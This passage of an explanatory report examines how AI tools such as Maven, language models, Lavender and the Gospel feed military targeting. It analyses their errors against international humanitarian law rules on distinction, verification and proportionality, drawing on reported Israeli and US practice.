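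In practice, nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the false-positive rate is hard to measure because testers need a large group of people known to be civilians. Small errors in these estimates matter. If the system in the first case wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians instead of 1 per cent, the share of people on the list who are civilians rises from 26 to 42 per cent.

### Ranking targets and matching weapons

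Ranking software orders the people and objects above the threshold, for example by their value to the enemy or how soon they may move. This order determines which ones staff examine first. Ranking can also place mistakes at the top of the list. If a model wrongly identifies a shopkeeper as a brigade commander, the shopkeeper will rank above hundreds of correctly identified foot soldiers.

For each target, the next program proposes a weapon. In a US headquarters, a specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and Maven can speed this up by finding the closest aircraft with suitable munitions. The proposal depends on which factors the software compares. Maven shows its users time, distance and fuel figures, all of which concern the attacker. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that such tools can also factor in weapon effectiveness and ways to reduce damage to civilians.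 If the software leaves those out, it may propose the nearest aircraft even though one further away carries a smaller bomb that would be sufficient.

Pairing does not correct an earlier misidentification. The Times analysis found that a precision strike had damaged the school in Minab, so the weapon seems to have hit the place its users chose.

### What language models do in Maven

Language models can work at several points in this chain because much of the material is text. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that the Maven Smart System can search large collections of intelligence reports, summarise them and draft possible courses of action. Palantir also offers tools for building small applications without writing code, and assistants that answer questions about a user's documents. At one point in the Iran war, daily use reached about 20 billion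 tokens, the short pieces of text that these models process. An NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster.

Accounts differ on how close Anthropic's Claude came to choosing targets. A source told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps operators coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the processes around a decision and do not find targets through computer vision. The Times reports that Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives Claude the largest role, stating that Central Command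 used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as "generating" targets. If a model processes thousands of reports and flags twelve locations for an officer, it has influenced which places may become targets, whatever that step is called. It is unclear from public accounts how often officers used the system this way.

Even less is known about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a court statement of June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a government version of Grok had helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. He wrote that Maven users used it for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) points out that he did not explain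 what it did in combat missions. The government submitted the statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, which gave Stanley a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS, by contrast, names Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions and considers it unclear which other models will join Claude.

Language models can also introduce errors by inventing facts, in fluent prose that resembles a good report. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and answering such questions is different from summarising documents that an analyst supplies. But a summary can mislead even when it contains no invented facts. If a report says that a building "may have served as a command post until 2016" and the summary calls it a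 "suspected command post", the officer reading the summary doesn't see the date, which was the most important part.

The model behind the interface can also change. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Two models may summarise the same reports differently, so an officer who has learned where one tends to go wrong may have to learn this again for another.

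### How errors pass from one system to the next

Later in the Airwars story, a drone films four people loading trucks outside the building that Christo's phone entered. Software identifies large boxes or crates and, from the figures' size and gait, "military-aged males". The analyst concludes that the crates hold material connected with recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike, although the video does not show what is in them. The crates look like weapons to the analyst because the file already describes Christo as a fighter, and they then seem to confirm that he is one. The message, score and video appear to agree, but the translation and the score have shaped how the analyst reads the video.

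Errors can also get back into the training data. Maven's users check the labels that its models produce, and developers retrain the models on newer data. If a user accepts a wrong label and developers include it in the next training set, the model may repeat the mistake with more confidence. A similar problem arises with synthetic data, which developers generate by computer when real data is scarce, as with pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers. Viveros Álvarez warns of a black box within a black box, in which one AI system creates the data that trains another and people may understand neither the first system nor what it has passed on.

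Opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its result, makes all these errors harder to find. Software can list the evidence behind a score, as it does for Christo, but the list may not show how much each item counted or whether the score would change without it. An investigator reconstructing the decision later has the same problem, and the model may have been replaced by then.

The usual remedy is to seek confirmation from other sources. Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of data. In the base-rate example, suppose analysts check all 36,700 people on the first list against a separate source that confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the civilians. That leaves 24,300 fighters and 970 civilians, and the wrong share of the list falls from 26 per cent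 to about 4 per cent. But this works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. If the score and the check both rely on the same phone records, the check may confirm most of the 9,700 civilians. An officer who cannot see what went into the score has no way to know which result to expect.

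## Identifying targets: distinction, doubt and the duty to verify

Whoever plans or decides on an attack against a person or building on a software-generated list must first establish that the target is lawful. Six provisions of Additional Protocol I govern this judgement, and most of their content also binds states that have not joined the Protocol, as customary law. The main dispute is over how sure an attacker must be and what follows when the evidence falls short.

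### What the rules require of a user

| Article of Protocol I | Rule | What the user of a target list must ask | Customary status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives | Is there a lawful target behind this entry? | Accepted for all conflicts |
| 50(1) | Anyone outside the armed forces is a civilian; in case of doubt, treat the person as one | Does doubt about this person remain after checking? | Definition widely accepted, presumption disputed |
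| 51(3) | Civilians have protection unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities | What is this person doing, and is it still going on? | Accepted for all conflicts, but its meaning is disputed |
| 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time | What does this building contribute now, and what would destroying it achieve? | Accepted for all conflicts, with a wider US reading |
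| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a home, school or place of worship has no military use | Does the evidence show military use today? | Disputed |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | Which available checks has nobody made? | Probably customary in all conflicts |

Both parts of the test in Article 52(2) depend on present circumstances, so an accurate record that the school building in Minab had once belonged to a naval base could not satisfy it in 2026. The United States interprets "effective contribution" more broadly than most states do, to include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds it.

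Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires commanders to make every feasible effort to verify a target. Many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Compliance depends on the checks a commander makes, so hitting the wrong house after every feasible check does not break this rule, but making no check does, even if the target happens to be right.

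Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify begins long before anyone reviews a particular name. A military first decides which classes of people it may lawfully attack, such as the fighters of a certain group. It then chooses how to sort people into that class, whether by a soldier's own observation, manual review of files or software, and which features to sort by. After that, it classifies individuals, and it must then find the right person before the attack. A mistake at any of these stages can make a civilian a target.

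Mistakes in the first stage are particularly hard to correct later. If lawyers wrongly treat all employees of a ministry as fighters, an analyst who confirms that a man works there repeats their mistake.

### Why a score cannot settle a person's status

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces. Membership of an armed group is harder to define. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. The US Defense Department takes a similar view and considers whether someone is formally or functionally part of the group. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts as members only people whose continuous function is to fight. An armed wing's bookkeeper may therefore be a target under the first two approaches but remains a civilian under the ICRC's.

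Civilians outside the group lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Firing a mortar meets all three conditions, but selling food to the mortar crew does not cause the harm directly.

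A behaviour score measures how closely a person's records resemble those of known members of an armed group. Suppose four men each score 85 out of 100 because they often call the same fighters, change phones every few months and have recently moved house. One commands a squad, another left the group two years ago, the third is the commander's brother, and the fourth is a civil defence worker who arranges rescues with the group. Only the squad commander is clearly a lawful target, because each man's legal status depends on what he does for the group and whether he still does it.

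Better training data would not remove this gap, because even a model that perfectly predicted whom analysts would label an "operative" would still apply the analysts' definition, which may not match the legal one.

The same problem arises with buildings. The IDF (2024) writes that the Gospel, one of its targeting tools, directs analysts to objects that may have a military affiliation with a terrorist group. Affiliation is a weaker test than the one in Article 52(2), so the analyst still has to establish what the building contributes to military action. A home does not become a military objective merely because a fighter sleeps there. If the fighter is the target, harm to the house and the family in it counts as civilian harm when the commander judges proportionality.

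### How certain an attacker must be

States do not read Article 50(1) as protecting everyone about whom an attacker has the slightest doubt. Under that literal reading, few attacks in any war would be lawful. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. In the Galić case of 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, from the information available, that the person was a combatant.

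The United States long denied that customary law contained any such presumption. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Defense Department objected that Article 52(3) shifts the burden of establishing how an object is used from the defender, who controls the object and knows its use, to the attacker, who has to guess. The department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* also rejected a legal presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the department reversed this guidance and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It did not say how strong that information must be.

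Israel told the ICRC, for the 2005 study of customary law, that the presumption for objects applies only when the commander has "significant" doubt, not when there is a slight possibility of error. Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard for people in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army.

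The American objection about burdens has some force when an enemy hides weapons in homes, but less when it is applied to the people inside. A man flagged by software does not know he is on a list and has no way to prove he is a civilian, whereas the attacker can investigate further or leave him alone.

The choice between a presumption of civilian status and a test of reasonable belief may make little practical difference to a careful commander. It matters most when there is hardly any evidence. Under a presumption, a person about whom the military knows almost nothing is presumed to be a civilian. Scoring software may still give that person a number, and a score of 50 could mean either that the evidence is mixed or that there is very little of it.

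### Whether a probability can express the standard

Neither the Protocol nor the Galić judgment states the standard as a probability. "Reasonable belief" might therefore mean 60 per cent to one officer and 95 per cent to another, and neither would have to disclose it. A fixed figure would give officers a common standard and let investigators see whether anyone had lowered it, but one number would not suit every situation. A soldier facing a man who may be about to shoot has seconds to decide and may die by waiting, while an officer choosing which house to bomb tonight can usually wait.

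A score out of 100 is not a probability unless testers have calibrated it, and even a calibrated score describes a group rather than an individual. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people with a certain score are fighters, and that an analyst could recognise eight of the ten civilians by listening to calls the military has already recorded. An officer who cites the 90 per cent figure without checking the calls has failed to take a feasible step to verify the target. An attack based on the same figure would be easier to justify if no recordings existed and waiting would endanger others.

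So whether an attacker has met the standard depends partly on how they reached their level of confidence. A military could reasonably require a minimum probability before listing anyone for further review, but it should not treat that probability as sufficient for an attack.

### What Israeli officers described

The most detailed public account of these tools in use comes from +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The magazine's November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could have handled and recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. A former officer said a person checked each target before an attack but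 did not need to spend much time on it.

Some figures in that article come from the military. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine using AI generated 100 a day. The IDF announced it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. The rate in 2021 was about 136 a day. These totals cover all targets, and it is unclear how many of them the Gospel suggested.

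Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes the use of AI to target people. Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI in the war told him that the Lavender system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The system had learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and searched for them in everyone else. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them supposedly junior.

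According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for each rating. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female target would be a software error.

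The sources said Lavender mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative. B. said most errors occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Someone who had worked with the team that trained the software said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. B. also said officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when they did not have enough targets.

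The 90 per cent figure is therefore less informative than it seems. The sample of several hundred was large enough for a fairly precise estimate, but the check counted affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. The figure also applies to the threshold in use that day, and lowering the threshold generally makes a list less accurate. A list of 37,000 that was 90 per cent correct would have contained 33,300 operatives, while Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad members could account for the difference, but so could the looser definition of an operative that B. described.

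### What the military has confirmed and denied

The IDF confirms that both tools exist and that analysts use them to identify targets, but it denies almost everything else in the sources' account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied having any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or is meant to predict whether a person is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

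The IDF published a more detailed explanation in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must examine the sources behind it and any other relevant sources. An authorised intelligence officer then has to approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A person's presence in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. Neither statement gives the number of people listed, an error rate or a review time.

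Some of the military's earlier remarks are hard to reconcile with these denials. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine reported. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the system he described does try to predict whether someone is a militant.

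The sources' account has weaknesses too. All six officers are anonymous, and their dates are hard to reconcile. One said that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after two weeks at most, but others said that approval to rely on Lavender came at about that time. Wolf treats the facts as disputed and uses the account only as an illustration. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the IDF favoured speed over accuracy.

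A later Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the Jerusalem Post, adds some support. It found that senior Israeli officers had argued over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. Wolf cites both the investigation and Abraham's article for the check that a target was male. The investigation adds little, though, if it relied on the same officers as Abraham's article.

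Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of IHL. Rehak, a computer scientist, describes its method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software a small group of confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, and it rates everyone by their similarity to the confirmed group. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, measuring how many civilians the software wrongly flags is difficult. Woodcock and Rehak rely on public reports, so they explain how Lavender allegedly works but do not confirm how officers used it.

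The largest addition is the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They say the intended target was often not in the house that the army bombed. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the film depicts mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions. Abraham and Szor had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so not all of it is new evidence. The IDF disputed the film's allegations after the Guardian put it online in December 2026, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

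### The verification rule on the officers' account

If the officers described the practice correctly, it is very hard to reconcile with Article 57(2)(a)(i). Listening for a male voice could catch only one kind of mistake. The army knew of others, and the check would never catch the most common one, a phone that had passed to another man. Staff had access to intelligence that might have revealed such mistakes, but the procedure did not require them to look at it.

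One of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Feasibility depends on time and staff, but 100 analysts working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in 37 days. Kochavi said that Israel's targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. These people had other work, and a slower process would have given some real fighters time to escape or attack. But the sources were describing men at home with their families, and most of these men posed no immediate threat. The army had no legal duty to attack everyone on the list, so it could have attacked fewer people and checked each of them properly.

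The practice also conflicts with the rule on doubt. One source said officers did not need to know whether the machine was right about a particular person, because the results were statistically acceptable. But Article 50(1) applies to each person, so an acceptable average does not resolve doubt about any one of them. Lowering the threshold on a slow day made people targets without any new evidence about them.

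Civil defence workers are civilians, and so are police officers unless they belong to the armed forces or fight. If developers labelled such people as operatives in the training data, they made a legal error in Wolf's first stage, and even a careful analyst who used the same definition would have approved the wrong people.

The evidence on verification is thinner for the Gospel. The sources described brief reviews but gave no error rate or review time. They said that target files for high-rise buildings usually contained some link to Hamas, sometimes limited to half a floor. Such a link does not show that destroying the tower would bring a definite military advantage, and frightening the population does not count as one. The air force's chief of staff said that every such attack had a legitimate military target. +972 Magazine does not establish that the Gospel selected these towers.

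### The verification rule on the military's account

The procedure the IDF describes can meet the duty to verify. Under it, a trained analyst examines the evidence for each target, a second officer approves it, and a commander decides with legal and humanitarian advice. Software used this way could even help with verification, for example by showing an analyst an old report that contradicts the suggestion.

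But a written procedure does not show whether staff followed it. It might have existed throughout the war while commanders let staff take shortcuts in the first weeks. In that case, the military's account of its rules and the officers' account of their work would both be accurate. Records of how long analysts spent on each file, which sources they opened and how many suggestions they rejected would help show whether they followed the procedure. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying if the military's own tests had found that one name in ten was wrong.

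The IDF emphasises that commanders assess every strike individually. In the +972 Magazine opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) objects that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a signature on each is little evidence of who is being killed. He is right that a series of approvals can hide a pattern, but the duty to verify still applies to each attack. Overall error rates can show whether the individual checks work.

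The published procedure also leaves a gap, because it requires the analyst to examine the sources behind a Gospel suggestion but to check additional sources only where they are relevant. Rereading the original evidence can reveal that the software misinterpreted it, but will not help if the evidence itself is wrong, for example because an informant lied or a database still links a phone to its previous owner.

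### When the second source already feeds the model

A second source provides little confirmation if it contains the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when the model already uses most of the available intelligence. Rehak lists phone locations, communications, video surveillance, payments, movements and family ties among the data behind Lavender.

The commander of Unit 8200, in a 2021 book that Abraham attributes to him, recommends giving a target machine as much information, of as many kinds, as possible. That may improve its predictions, but it also makes the overlap harder to avoid, because each source used in the model leaves one fewer for checking it.

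The first requirement is a record that traces each item of information to the original intercept, image or informant. Two reports from different agencies may rely on the same phone call, and without such a record neither the analyst nor the commander can tell whether the reports have separate sources.

A military can keep one kind of evidence out of the model and use it only to check the model's output. For example, developers might train and run the model without informants' reports, which analysts would consult afterwards. The model might perform worse, but the check would be more informative. If the source is already in the model, developers can recalculate a person's score without it. If the score falls from 90 to 40 when they remove one phone number, it depends heavily on that number.

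Evidence the model has already used can still help if the analyst uses it to answer a different question. Lavender reportedly looked for communication patterns, so an analyst who listens to what is said on a call could learn that the speaker is a paramedic. New evidence, such as current video of who is carrying the phone, also helps. But if analysts use the same incorrect phone record to choose which house to film, even clear video of a man arriving there may show the wrong man.

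Seeing a score first can bias how an analyst reads the rest of the file, as it did with Christo in the Airwars story. One way to prevent this is to have someone assess the file without the score and write down a conclusion before comparing it with the score. Supervisors can also mix in files of people known to be civilians and check how often analysts reject them as targets.

Finally, to avoid training the model on past mistakes, developers should not label approved targets as confirmed militants in the training data unless separate evidence, such as captured documents, confirms their identity.

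The law requires every feasible check before an attack. This does not always mean a second source, which may not be feasible in an emergency. If a house has been on a list for several days, the attacker would need a good reason for not having looked for a second source.

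## Estimating civilian harm: proportionality

An attack on a verified fighter or weapons store is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits any attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), anyone who plans or decides on an attack must not launch it if they expect that result.

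The rule concerns what an attacker expects, so commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them before the attack. In the Galić case, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who expects two civilian deaths may comply with the rule even if the bomb kills thirty, unless the available information indicated the higher number.

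### What software can estimate

Software is most useful for estimating civilian harm because the estimate depends on questions of fact, even if the answers are uncertain. These questions include how far fragments fly, whether a wall will collapse and how many people are usually in a building at night.

Military advantage is harder to estimate. A program can calculate the chance that a bomb will destroy a bridge, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan. That value may be high the day before an enemy column needs to cross and close to nothing the day after.

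Software cannot calculate whether civilian harm is excessive, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. A programmer who invented one, for example by deciding that killing a company commander justifies four civilian deaths, would be making the judgement that the law requires of the attacker, without knowing anything about the attack. A model trained on past decisions would only predict which strikes commanders approve, whether or not those strikes are lawful.

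### From warhead to casualty figure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) details the US method for estimating civilian casualties, which uses formulas instead of machine learning. A 2024 version has replaced that instruction, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same five levels of analysis. Schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands also use the course. Analysts can do the analysis by hand or with software.

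The analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional US weapon. If the area contains no civilian buildings, other protected objects or special hazards such as toxic chemicals, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller areas based on particular weapons, warheads and fuzes.

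At the fourth level, the analyst considers what nearby buildings are made of, because the main danger to people indoors is collapsing walls and debris. The bomb must now explode underground or inside the target, so that the ground or the target contains most of its fragments.

If civilian buildings remain inside the hazard area, the analyst estimates casualties. A reference table gives the typical number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building, such as an apartment block, school or restaurant, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The formula for each building is:

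expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half. The analyst adds the results and rounds up to a whole number.

Staff then compare the total with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), a number set in the rules of engagement. If the total exceeds the cut-off at night but not by day, they can restrict the attack to daytime. If it exceeds the cut-off at all times, the secretary of defense or the president must approve the attack, unless they have delegated that authority.

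The cut-off determines who may approve the attack. Whether the harm would be excessive is a separate question under the instruction. French doctrine published by CICDE (2014), the armed forces' doctrine centre, similarly describes damage estimation as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

### How one old figure changes the approval

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A military plans a night attack on a workshop where fighters assemble rockets. A three-storey apartment block next door measures 60 by 40 feet and has a total floor area of 7,200 square feet. Half of that area is inside the hazard radius, so the affected area is 3,600 square feet. The casualty factor is 1 because part of the block is in the inner half of the radius. The cut-off is 10.

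| Occupancy figure used | People per 1,000 sq ft at night | Expected casualties at night | Expected casualties by day | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war table | 2.5 | 9 | 6 | The commander in the field |
| Current, with displaced families | 10 | 36 | 29 | The secretary of defense or the president |

The pre-war table is based on about three people in each of the block's six flats. Since it was compiled, families from a bombed district have moved in, and each flat now holds about twelve. For the same weapon, building and formula, the correct estimate is now four times as high. Attacking by day would no longer bring the estimate below the cut-off, because the displaced families have no jobs or schools to go to.

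If nobody updates the figure, the commander approves the strike on an estimate of nine, and the senior officials who should have decided never review the strike, though their review might have caught the mistake.

The casualty factor can change the estimate just as much. If staff moved the aimpoint so that the block fell only in the outer half of the radius, the estimate would drop from 36 to nine or fewer. This could reflect a real reduction in risk, but such a sudden drop also shows how approximate the method is.

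### What the estimate leaves out

Under the US instruction, analysts must never present the result as a precise casualty count. The method does not account for unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. If the latest images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. Images can go out of date much sooner in a city where people are fleeing from one district to another.

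The estimate also depends on identifying the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The formula counts people inside the target only if analysts know that civilians use the building or are being held there as human shields. If analysts had applied it to the school in Minab under the building's old military label, it would not have counted the children inside.

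Most of the civilian harm from a strike may come after the strike itself. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), a post by a legal researcher on the ICRC's law and policy blog, gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both a military and a city. A strike at night might hit nobody, so a formula that counts people near the explosion would give a figure of zero. But the loss of power could stop water pumps and hospital equipment for weeks.

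Geairon argues that IHL requires attackers to consider the indirect effects of an attack when they are foreseeable. States disagree about how far this duty extends. The US *Law of War Manual* excludes remote harms but includes deaths expected very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital loses electricity.

AI could help a military estimate the harm from a power cut. Energy companies already model how one failure spreads through a grid, and similar software could predict how long a cut would last and which hospitals it would affect. Geairon thinks such tools raise the standard of care, since they make more harm foreseeable. She also warns that wartime data often miss improvised repairs and the informal routes by which people get aid. A commander who relies on the model might then overlook serious harm.

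### The allowances reported in Gaza

Two of the Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham said that, early in the war, the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. In earlier conflicts, according to his sources, it had authorised no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants (summarised in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*). They said the army had on several occasions approved the killing of more than 100 civilians when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. The army also preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply.

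The officers also said that software estimated the number of people in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If a house had taken in relatives, the estimate would fall as the real number rose. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to the sources, some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building.

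The army reportedly used alerts from Where's Daddy? to learn when a man on the target list had entered his family's home. The US method uses time of day to find when fewer civilians are present. Where's Daddy? reportedly had the opposite effect, because a man is most likely to be with his wife and children when he is at home. One officer told Abraham that the army bombed operatives in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

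The alert also did not guarantee that the man would still be there when the bomb fell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes a source who said he had many times taken part in attacks on houses when the target was not at home, and that the result was killing a family "for no reason". Such a strike brings none of the expected military advantage.

The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the Guardian that its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

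The officers' account in Abraham's article has some support from the New York Times, which reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement after that day's attacks, but said its methods complied with the law.

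The number may have been a limit on an officer's authority, like the US cut-off, with each strike still requiring a separate judgement. Or officers may have treated any number below it as acceptable. The military's reply fits the first reading, but one of Abraham's sources said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist", which supports the second.

### Why a preset number is not an assessment

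If officers treated the number as permission, they were not applying the proportionality rule. Two junior fighters may have the same rank, but one may be about to launch a rocket while the other guards an empty warehouse. Killing the first brings a much greater military advantage, so civilian harm that would be lawful in that attack may be excessive in an attack on the second. Even one expected civilian death can be excessive if the advantage is small enough. The number also leaves out injuries and destroyed homes, which the rule includes.

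An allowance may also be based on the assumption that every strike will hit a fighter. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people on a list are fighters and that the listed person is at home in 80 per cent of strikes. If these errors are independent, only 72 of every 100 strikes will hit a fighter. All 100 strikes endanger families, including the 28 that bring none of the intended military advantage. A commander who assumes that every strike will hit a fighter overestimates the average advantage by almost 40 per cent.

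A limit on civilian deaths per target does not cap the total, because the same limit permits more deaths when a system produces more targets. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. At 15 civilians for each of them, the army could have killed 555,000 civilians, almost a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit. The actual death toll was far lower.

### Does counting narrow judgement?

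*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that turning civilian harm into numbers narrows a commander's judgement, and that AI makes this worse by producing the numbers faster and for more targets. A fixed cut-off encourages staff to ask whether an estimate falls below it instead of whether the harm is justified. They give less attention to facts that do not fit the formula, and come to see civilians as data points.

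She also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. In the apartment-block example, a commander who has already seen the estimate of nine might raise it to 15 on learning about the displaced families, although the right figure is 36. Commanders who repeatedly accept a system's estimates may also lose the skill to make the judgement themselves. Her later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, so she does not blame AI for starting it.

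Anchoring is well established in psychology, but Dorsey's argument about commanders rests mainly on legal analysis and reports from recent wars. This evidence does not show that commanders would protect civilians better without a numerical estimate. A commander who sees no estimate may assume that a building is empty.

Supporters of non-combatant casualty cut-off values (NCVs) say these limits force commanders to consider civilian casualties. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that without an NCV or something similar there is no "forcing mechanism" for discussing what level of casualties is acceptable. The United States removed NCVs from its doctrine in 2018.

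The effect of a cut-off depends on where a military sets it and what checks apply below it. With a cut-off of zero, any expected civilian death requires a senior decision. With a cut-off of 20 and no further checks, a junior officer can approve a strike that is expected to kill a large family. Holewinski's defence is stronger in the first case, and Dorsey's criticism is stronger in the second.

Recording numerical estimates also helps a military find mistakes. If it records an estimate of nine deaths before each strike and later finds that such strikes kill 20 people on average, it can correct its method, which it could not do with a commander's unrecorded impression. According to an argument quoted in Defense Daily, such comparisons could also reveal estimates that are too high, which would give commanders more freedom to attack. The Pentagon says it already uses analysis of past strikes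 to update its method. The comparison is useful only if investigators count the dead accurately, which is difficult from the air when people are buried under rubble.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to make the law, including the proportionality rule, more objective. Software needs precise instructions, so militaries will have to define terms they now leave to a commander's discretion. This could make decisions more consistent and easier to review. But even if everyone agreed that the strike on the workshop would cause 36 casualties, two reasonable commanders could still disagree about whether destroying the workshop justified that harm.

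## Precautions when targets are produced at speed

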